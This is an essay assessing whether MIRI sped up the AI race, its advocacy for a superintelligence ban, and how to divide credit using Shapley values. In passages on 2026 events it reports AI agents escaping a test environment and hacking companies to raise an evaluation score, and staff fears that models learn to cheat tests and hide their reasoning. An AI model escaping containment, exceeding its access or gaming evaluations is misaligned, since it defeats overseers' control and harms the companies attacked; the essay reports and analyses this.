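The argument that MIRI sped up the race starts with the claim that its warnings made AGI seem near and important to the people who went on to build it. Sam Altman has said this about himself and others at OpenAI, while Legg credits Ray Kurzweil. Dario Amodei already knew MIRI's arguments when he joined the field in 2014, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he writes that he joined because recent progress had convinced him that AI would be the best way to speed up medical research.

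The warnings may have done more to supply these companies with staff. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes how its reporter routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. Some of Yudkowsky's young followers went to work for MIRI, and others joined companies like OpenAI and Google. The profile doesn't give figures for how many of them work on safety and how many on making the models more capable.

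Concern about safety can lead people into work that makes AI more powerful. CTV News reports that Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He quit in September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Nothing connects Coxon to MIRI, but his move shows that a company's reputation for caution can attract skilled people who then advance its AI.

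MIRI's part in the founding, funding and rivalry of AI companies is clearest for DeepMind. OpenAI was founded partly in reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic partly in reaction to OpenAI, so even a small influence in 2010 could have had large effects later, though those effects also depended on many other people's decisions.

The best evidence for the last step, that the new companies brought powerful AI closer, comes from the history of language models. henryaj draws on the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI planned the successor to GPT-2. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one new model. Many of his colleagues doubted this would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually, but he got his way. henryaj also credits a small group of effective altruists with working out early that language models improve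 predictably as they get larger, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.

Amodei and Paul Christiano also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. They meant it as an alignment technique. According to henryaj, it also turned programs that only continued a text into helpful assistants, which made it essential for building dangerous AI. But henryaj admits that all of this might have happened anyway.

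Amodei partly concedes the last step. Anthropic hopes to pull other companies towards safer practices, which he thinks works better from a leading position, but he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up AI development, but much less that it owes its existence to MIRI. MIRI's role in DeepMind's first investment is clear, but the investment's effect on today's AI is hard to trace.

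### What would have happened anyway

The technology behind today's AI came from outside MIRI's circle. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on graphics chips designed for video games. Google soon approached them, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and neural networks later became the basis of systems such as GPT-4.

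Computing was also getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to anyone's fear of AI. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more than a decade of evidence supports the rule that AI becomes more capable as the computing power behind it grows. Falling computing prices limit the advantage of an early start, because a company founded two years later could buy better chips for the same money and make up some of the lost time. If MIRI's introduction brought DeepMind's work forward by two years, it may have brought powerful AI forward by less.

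Large companies were interested in AGI too. Google already had people working on it in 2011, and both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. In 2017 Google's researchers published the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on.

These facts are good evidence against the claim that there would be no race without MIRI and its allies, but weaker evidence against the claim that the race would have started later. Cheap computing makes a large model affordable, but somebody still has to decide to build one, and henryaj doubts that anyone else was keen to spend millions of dollars on training language models. Google had the money and the design, yet OpenAI bet on scaling first. A speedup of zero to two years seems plausible, and nobody has the evidence to narrow that range much.

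### Whether worried founders have behaved better

MIRI's defenders also reply that the race would have happened anyway, but with less careful people in front. Some of them had expected AGI to come from a financial firm or a large technology company with no interest in the danger. They think it is much better that DeepMind and OpenAI lead the field, and they credit Yudkowsky for that.

Amodei has a more detailed version of this argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

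thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once. It may encourage competitors to adopt its safety practices, but it also encourages them to build superintelligence faster. If even the best current practices are badly inadequate, as thezvi believes, this is a poor trade. Amodei also says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for being at the front.

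Yudkowsky rejects the reply that his defenders rely on. He told The New York Times that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest and that some of Anthropic's employees were noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference". If he is right, MIRI gained nothing by making founders more worried, and any acceleration it caused did only harm.

The events of 2026 test whether founders who worry about AI risk behave differently. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

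A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy researcher who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a neutral party checking that everyone else did too.

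It is hard to know how much credit MIRI should get for the letter. The signatories include the chief scientist of Meta, whose leaders did not come from MIRI's circle. Twenty years of argument may finally have reached such people, or runaway hacking agents might have alarmed them even if they had never read about alignment. The timing suggests that the incident, which happened at a company founded in the name of safety, mattered a lot.

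Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than signatures. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model and adopted new safety practices after finding that the model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

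On November 30, both companies also asked for limits on themselves. Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block unsafe models, and perhaps make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build its successor. Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

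The race continued in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models the same month their leaders called for a slower pace. None of the companies had by then named a model it would delay as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The White House accord they signed at the end of the month was voluntary. Two months later, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws, no real enforcement and more powerful models.

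On November 24 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes two of their worries, that training models by rewarding them for passing tests can teach them to cheat and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some employees wanted training to stop, while others thought the problem was fixable. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety. Both companies replied that they might slow their releases, and Anthropic said it might do so even if that hurt the company.

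David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, asked why the leading AI companies needed anyone's permission to slow down. In a post that Townhall reproduced in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that their companies were at the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He suspected they wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. The companies usually answer that whoever slows down alone will lose ground to someone less careful.

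That answer is reasonable, but it also supports the charge against MIRI. A single company with a long lead could slow down on its own, whereas several close rivals would have to agree to slow down together. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, and the Defense Department cut back its use of the model. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes. If MIRI's influence added even one competitor to the race, that may have done more harm than starting the race earlier.

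Worry about AI has also not stopped people from starting competing companies. In early 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and about four months later he announced a new AI company, xAI. Evidence from 2026 suggests that founders who fear AI are willing to warn the public, ask for regulation and accept delays of some weeks. This is better than one would expect from leaders who didn't care, but they have not given up the race.

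### A break-even calculation

Suppose that MIRI's influence brought powerful AI forward by $m$ months, and that each lost month added $r$ percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Let $B$ be the number of percentage points by which people reduced that risk because of MIRI. MIRI's influence then did more good than harm if

$$B > m \times r.$$

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of these quantities. If MIRI brought powerful AI forward by six months and each month added 0.2 percentage points of risk, it added 1.2 points in total. MIRI lowered risk overall only if the field it helped build removed more than that. The six months can be an average, such as a 40% chance that the whole chain of influence is real and brought AI forward by fifteen months, and a 60% chance that MIRI made no difference to the timing.

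One can estimate $r$ from what people in the field believe. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. If one extra year halved a 25% risk, each extra month would lower it by about 1 percentage point.

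Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If removing the same 25 points took ten years of steady work, each month would remove only about 0.2 points. The monthly figure would be higher if the starting risk were higher.

Amodei also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, a month lost that early was worth very little, perhaps 0.02 points.

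The table shows how many points MIRI's influence would have to remove to break even.

| Months brought forward | At 0.02 points a month | At 0.2 points a month | At 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 24 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 24 |

If MIRI's influence removed 2 points and a month is worth 0.02 points, MIRI comes out ahead in every row, and would come out behind only if it had brought AI forward by more than eight years. If a month is worth 1 point, MIRI comes out behind once the acceleration exceeds two months. The length of the acceleration decides the result only in the middle column, where MIRI comes out ahead if the acceleration is under ten months and behind if it is longer.

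Doubling either $r$ or $m$ doubles the harm, but the plausible values of $r$ differ by a factor of 50 and those of $m$ by a factor of 12, if one leaves out the possibility that MIRI had no effect on timing. Whether MIRI did more good than harm therefore depends mostly on what a lost month was worth. That value could even be negative. If a delay mainly gave an authoritarian government time to take the lead, as Amodei fears, then bringing AI forward in democratic countries might have made everyone safer. henryaj suspects the opposite, that American companies sped up to stay ahead of China and so started a race with it.

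How much a speedup matters depends on which months were lost. Suppose researchers would have had three years between the first models worth studying and the first ones capable of causing a catastrophe. If MIRI's influence made both arrive six months earlier, researchers would still have three years, but they would lose six months from the period before, when they had no such models to study. Those months had some value, because the field could have grown and governments could have prepared, but probably not much. If competition instead shortened the three years to two and a half, researchers would lose six months from the period when they could use the time best.

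MIRI's best-documented contribution to the race was helping DeepMind get its first investment in 2010. This seems to have sped up AI development early on, when losing a month mattered less than it does today, which makes the charge against MIRI less serious. MIRI's responsibility for the number of companies competing now is much less certain.

It also means that a short delay now could make up for a longer acceleration in the past. At 1 point a month, a six-week delay would gain about 1.4 points, more than the 0.12 points lost at the lowest rate if MIRI made advanced AI arrive six months sooner. But every leading company would have to wait six weeks, and when Anthropic alone delays its training, its rivals can keep going.

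The benefit, $B$, also covers only the reduction in risk that would not have happened without MIRI. If MIRI was responsible for a tenth of the safety field's achievements, the field would have to reduce risk by 12 points for MIRI's share to reach 1.2. Counting recruits does not establish the size of $B$ either, because the surveys that Asya Bergal described included employees of AI companies among the people doing valuable work. Some of those employees may be helping AI arrive sooner rather than making it safer.

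## MIRI's influence on public debate and policy since 2023

Since 2023 MIRI has tried to stop the AI race by persuading governments and the public that it will end in disaster. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time, and GPT-4 was more capable than some of them had predicted. People outside the field were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a 2023 Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, then majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause a doomsday. Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. He wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

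MIRI gave its reasoning in a communications strategy that May. It wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, though not forever. It thinks it would be tragic if people never built AI smarter than themselves, but wants them to wait until they know how to do it safely. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decide to.

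MIRI expected ordinary politics to weaken most bills into ineffective compromises. It thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore set out to reach politicians, the people who advise them (especially on national security) and voters. It left protests and demos of dangerous AI to other groups.

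According to MIRI, its communications team had two people at the start of 2024. *MIRI Newsletter 125* reports that the team had grown from five to thirteen by early 2026. A separate technical governance team works out how a halt could operate. One of its members, Brian Abeyta, used to be Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council (MIRI, 2025). MIRI projected that it would spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which covers most of the governance work.

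### The essay in Time

In March 2023, Yudkowsky replied in Time magazine to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, arguing that the six-month pause it proposed was nowhere near enough. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and shut down the large computing clusters. If a country outside the agreement built a new cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

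According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the essay was the most viewed page on Time's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. Those questions are the most direct known effect of MIRI's campaign.

It is harder to tell whether the essay persuaded people. One effective altruist sent it to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend struggled to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought the experts' worry justified slowing down drastically. Another supported safeguards but found the essay overwrought.

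In the same online discussion, several people objected to the airstrikes. One wrote that the plan made sense for someone like Yudkowsky, who was nearly certain of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. A defender pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Someone replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if China refused to join, and Yudkowsky's plan depends heavily on China agreeing.

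### The book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI reported that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list but gave no sales figure. It also said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The ranking partly reflects MIRI's existing following, because Soares had asked supporters to order early to get the book onto the list.

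MIRI admits that reviews of the book were often polarised. The New Yorker put it on its list of the year's best, while Watkins called it "not a serious book" in the New Statesman. He thought the best part was a short story about an AI called Sable that starts killing people with engineered pandemics. Much of his review is about Yudkowsky's character and friends, and he does little to answer the book's argument. Other readers made the more useful complaint that the book offers hardly any experimental evidence. A defender replied that one can reason soundly about a future machine without having one to test.

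Soares was more impressed by the reaction from national security professionals. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he writes that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven of them to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This suggests that a blunt message does not necessarily put such people off. But the sample is small, and most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment.

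### A treaty to halt AI

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its main proposal two months after the book. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The treaty would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain research.

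If a limit on training can be enforced, it is because training takes so much hardware. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame (*'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, 2026) that building a frontier model requires tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. He wants the United States and China to treat these chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone.

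Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would gradually stop working. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed lowering the limit over time. Restricting research could also help by slowing these improvements, though counting chips is easier than finding out what a few people are working on.

Officials have been willing to hear from the team. It took part in working groups on the European Union's AI rules, and one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025. MIRI says that people in governments and think tanks have called the team's work useful, but none of this commits any government to a halt.

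### Members of Congress

In December 2025 MIRI said that various members of Congress, whom it did not name, had told it the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. A few months earlier, Soares had written that none of the members who praised the book in private were yet willing to endorse it in public. Politicians often compliment authors, so private praise is weak evidence that the book changed anyone's mind.

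Senator Bernie Sanders is the most promising named example of MIRI's influence on policy. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him on superintelligence in early 2026, according to *MIRI Newsletter 125*. On April 30 he hosted an online forum about AI's threat to human existence, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

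The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. The permanent ban goes further than MIRI, which wants people to build superintelligence eventually. But the pause is milder than what MIRI wants, because development could restart as soon as the rules were in place, even if nobody had solved alignment.

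The order of events is consistent with MIRI having influenced Bernie Sanders, but he gives other reasons for proposing a ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, cites AI systems that had escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies, and AI companies' admissions that they did not fully understand the technology. It doesn't mention MIRI. At the April forum, Sanders cited a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. He had also met senior technology executives in California, according to his Senate office's *'Slow this thing down'*. MIRI may well have strengthened his worry or suggested what to ask for, but after the hacking incidents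 he might have proposed a ban without its help.

Some of MIRI's earlier influence may also have reached Congress indirectly. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, his colleague Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had helped enter the field, publicly backed his warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* describes how Sanders and Casar used the warnings to press for their ban. Politicians have more reason to listen to Hubinger than to Yudkowsky, because Hubinger is warning about his own employer's product.

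### What else changed people's minds

MIRI gives much of the credit to other people and events. Its 2024 strategy update described public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in AI, as seemingly pivotal in the previous year's change of mood. A more recent MIRI post says that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and connects this to Coxon's resignation, calls by AI companies' leaders and staff for a slowdown, and the incidents of AI escaping control. These accounts are believable because MIRI depends on donations and so has an incentive to claim more credit than this.

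Politicians cite the same sources. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that late in 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence because of warnings from engineers and scientists at the leading companies, and that Sanders cited Hinton.

The AI systems themselves persuaded some people more than any expert did. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (The Intrinsic Perspective, 2026) is by an essayist who had worried about AI but became sceptical after using GPT-4 regularly and finding it a bad writer and thinker. Over the summer of 2026, AI solved some of the greatest open problems in mathematics, and rogue AI agents committed what the essayist counts as at least 20 felonies. The essayist now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies. MIRI could not have produced that evidence, but it had spent years explaining why a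 capable AI might cheat or escape, which probably made people less likely to treat the incidents as ordinary computer crime.

Other groups were campaigning too. The Future of Life Institute helped publicise a declaration of AI priorities whose backers included Sanders and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. PauseAI, a protest movement, lobbies for a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, according to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*. If MIRI had stayed out of politics, others would still have called for a halt, though probably with a less detailed plan for enforcing it.

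The general public had not adopted MIRI's priorities by spring 2026. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked the threat to human existence lowest among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Much of the anger at AI companies therefore had little to do with MIRI's argument.

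In June, MIRI announced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will become more open to the argument about extinction (MIRI's *Announcing* (2026)). Its other results that quarter included an opinion piece in The Hill and a debate on AI at which the host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, declared his support for a treaty banning superintelligence. Soares was one of six panellists, so MIRI can claim only part of the credit for his declaration.

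MIRI has had few ways to measure its own effect. In 2024 it said it was hard to tell which channels worked, so it was trying many. At the end of 2025 it was still looking to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats were effective.

### Whether the demand for a halt backfires

Many people have told MIRI to be more diplomatic. After the Time essay, one critic predicted that its demand would fail and discredit people who worked on alignment, making it harder for them to work with anyone who hoped to use AI for good. Another commenter worried that if nothing terrible happened for a few years, people would ignore the next warning. Critics of the AI industry complain instead that talk of extinction is itself a kind of hype and distracts from the harm AI already does. The podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 called Sanders's forum part of his "descent into doomerism".

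MIRI replies that people have already tried understatement and it failed. Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and include much stronger rules. They did not take this advice, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect big companies from competition, because annual reports were too weak a demand to come from people who expected everyone to die.

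Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. He gives more weight to the praise for his book, which also surprised the drafter. But the drafter pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. Soares also describes a dinner where he encouraged other guests to speak frankly to an elected official. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The story illustrates how advocates can underestimate their audience, but Soares chose it himself and did not name the official.

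MIRI is also less absolute in practice than its slogan. In November 2025 its governance team called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that falls well short of a halt, "an exciting step". Milder proposals have gained support since MIRI started demanding a halt, and the heads of the leading AI companies now ask for a slower pace. This would be unlikely if MIRI's demands had badly discredited moderate measures. Those measures might still have done better without MIRI, since the hacking incidents helped every kind of regulation.

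Neither approach had won over the White House by the time Sanders and Casar unveiled their full bill on September 23. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, and Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he did not know the word had a specific meaning. Casar and Sanders want Democrats to make the ban a top priority. That gives MIRI's cause a place in one party's programme but may make it harder for Republicans to support, even though Bannon endorsed the book.

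## Ways to divide the credit, with a worked example

According to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Greg Casar, who announced the ban on superintelligence with Bernie Sanders, became worried about extinction through Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Zvi says the book prepared Casar to react when AI agents hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If Casar needed both the book and the alarming news before he would act, MIRI and Coxon can each say that he would not have proposed the ban without them. Most of what people credit to MIRI also had several contributors, and it is hard to say how much of the result belongs to each.

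### Why separate claims do not add up

The simplest way to measure a contribution is to ask what would have happened without it. Let $N$ be everyone who contributed to a result, and let $v(S)$ be the value that would have resulted if only the people in group $S$ had taken part. The *counterfactual impact* of contributor $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without $i$.

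This is a sensible way to assess one person's impact, but the answers for different people often don't add up to the total impact. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, imagines that Alice and Bob each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. The project needs both donations, so each donor has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, and together they can claim 30, twice the good they did. The method can also lead them to choose badly. If each could instead fund a separate project worth 10 units, they would do 20 units of good in total. But donors who want the highest counterfactual impact will prefer the joint project, because 15 is more than 10.

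Charities can mislead donors in the same way. Sempere describes a case in which saving a life requires a charity to deliver the help, GiveWell to research the charity, Peter Singer to make such giving popular, and a donor. All four can claim to have saved the life. If each spent $5,000, saving another life the same way would cost $20,000, but each would report a cost of $5,000.

Measuring credit by counterfactual impact can also mean that nobody gets credit for a result. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either one hadn't, the world would still have had calculus from the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero.

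Both mistakes, giving too much credit and giving too little, are easy to make with MIRI's history. Yudkowsky's introduction, Hassabis's preparation and Thiel's money may all have been necessary for DeepMind's first investment, so each of the three men could claim all the credit for it. By 2014, several people were able to warn the public about AI, so any one of them could seem unnecessary.

### The Shapley value

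In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule that avoids both problems. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time, in a random order, and that each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds. A contributor's *Shapley value* is the average of that credit over every possible order. With $n$ contributors, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

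The bracket is what $i$ adds to group $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

No other rule has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the whole result. Interchangeable contributors get equal shares, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. Somebody who never adds anything gets nothing. Dividing two results separately gives each person the same total as dividing them together.

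The rule assumes that a single number can express what each group would have achieved without the others. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, also assumes that players value their winnings on the same scale and can transfer them freely. Dividing credit for a research field requires no transfers, but it still requires a common scale, which people who disagree about whether faster AI is good will not have.

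They also require guessing how history would have gone with every possible group of contributors, when we have seen what happened with only one. Three contributors can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and twenty can form more than a million.

*Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, meaning what the player can expect before the game begins. Using it to assign credit afterwards goes beyond this, and makes sense if credit should reflect how much the result depended on each person, but not if it should reflect effort or courage.

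### A funder and two advocates

Suppose a research field worth 100 points arises if a funder pays for it and at least one of two advocates, MIRI and Nick Bostrom, makes the case. Either advocate would persuade the funder without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, while the funder has 100. The table shows what each of the three adds in the six possible orders.

| Order of joining | MIRI adds | Bostrom adds | Funder adds |
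|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Bostrom, funder | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| MIRI, funder, Bostrom | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bostrom, MIRI, funder | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bostrom, funder, MIRI | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Funder, MIRI, Bostrom | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder, Bostrom, MIRI | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |

In four of the orders, an advocate is already there when the funder joins, so the funder creates the field. When the funder joins first, the next advocate to join creates it. In reality MIRI came first, then Bostrom, then Open Philanthropy, so crediting each only for what they added on arrival would give Open Philanthropy all the credit. Averaging over all the orders prevents this.

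Shapley found the same shares for a market in which two people each own a right-hand glove, a third owns a left-hand glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. The third person gets about 67 cents because left-hand gloves are scarce. The funder in the example likewise gets four times as much as MIRI only because it is harder to replace.

The result therefore depends on who else was available. If a second funder would have paid for the field, each of the four contributors gets 25 points, although none of them has counterfactual impact. If there is only one funder but a third advocate, such as Stuart Russell, could also have persuaded it, the funder gets 75 points and each advocate gets 8.3.

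The split also depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. If the money would have done 40 points of good in another field, the advocates helped add only 60. They then get 10 points each, and the funder gets 80. Anyone who credits MIRI with Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety should subtract the good the money would have done elsewhere.

The example treats MIRI and Bostrom as substitutes, which is only partly true. Bostrom's book drew on MIRI's work, and MIRI's arguments did not persuade Holden Karnofsky between 2007 and 2012. If the funder would have acted only after hearing from both advocates, all three contributors were necessary and each gets a third of the credit. Whether either advocate could have succeeded without the other is uncertain, and this affects the answer as much as the choice of method does.

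### If the field starts three years late

MIRI may also have affected when the field began. Suppose that without MIRI, Bostrom and the funder would have started it three years later. If a field that starts on time has twenty useful years, worth 5 points each, it is worth 100 points and the late one is worth 85. Assume that MIRI and the funder could still have started it on time without Bostrom.

MIRI now adds 15 points when it joins last, instead of nothing, and it joins last in two of the six orders. It still adds 100 in the one order where it joins after the funder and before Bostrom, so its average is (100 + 15 + 15) / 6, or 21.7. Bostrom adds 85 in one order and nothing in the others, for an average of 14.2. The funder gets the remaining 64.2. MIRI's counterfactual impact rises from 0 to 15.

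More generally, if the delay subtracts $D$ points, MIRI's Shapley value is $(100 + 2D)/6$. The next table shows the result for different values of $D$.

| Points lost without MIRI | MIRI's counterfactual impact | MIRI's Shapley value | Bostrom's | Funder's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 15 | 15 | 21.7 | 14.2 | 64.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

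The two methods give MIRI equal credit when the delay loses 25 points. MIRI gets more credit from Shapley values if the loss is smaller, and more from counterfactual impact if it is larger. An admirer who thinks the early years were decisive will therefore prefer counterfactual impact, while one who thinks others would soon have caught up will prefer Shapley values.

The loss could also be a worse field rather than a later one. In *evalu's shortform*, evalu credits Yudkowsky and other early figures with tying AI safety to careful reasoning. Without them, evalu can easily imagine a movement of smart, passionate people too panicked to think clearly. Someone replied that GiveWell and the effective altruists brought good habits of their own. Both points are plausible, so $D$ should include some allowance for quality, but less than evalu suggests.

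$D$ could even be negative. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere credits a British parliamentary group on future generations with giving later work a head start of more than two years, but also worries that such a group can stop a better one from forming. If MIRI displaced a better organisation, or deterred enough researchers, the field might have been worth 110 points without it. MIRI's counterfactual impact would then be −10, but its Shapley value would still be 13.3, because that value also counts the order in which MIRI creates the field before Bostrom arrives. The negative number is the right one for judging whether the world was better off with MIRI.

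### Institute or founder

The shares also depend on who counts as a single contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that get 500,000 more people in an Indian state vaccinated. It could not have done this without the government's clinics. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's Shapley value is half of the total, or 250,000 people. If the government instead counts as ten agencies that were all necessary, the charity's share is one eleventh, or about 45,000.

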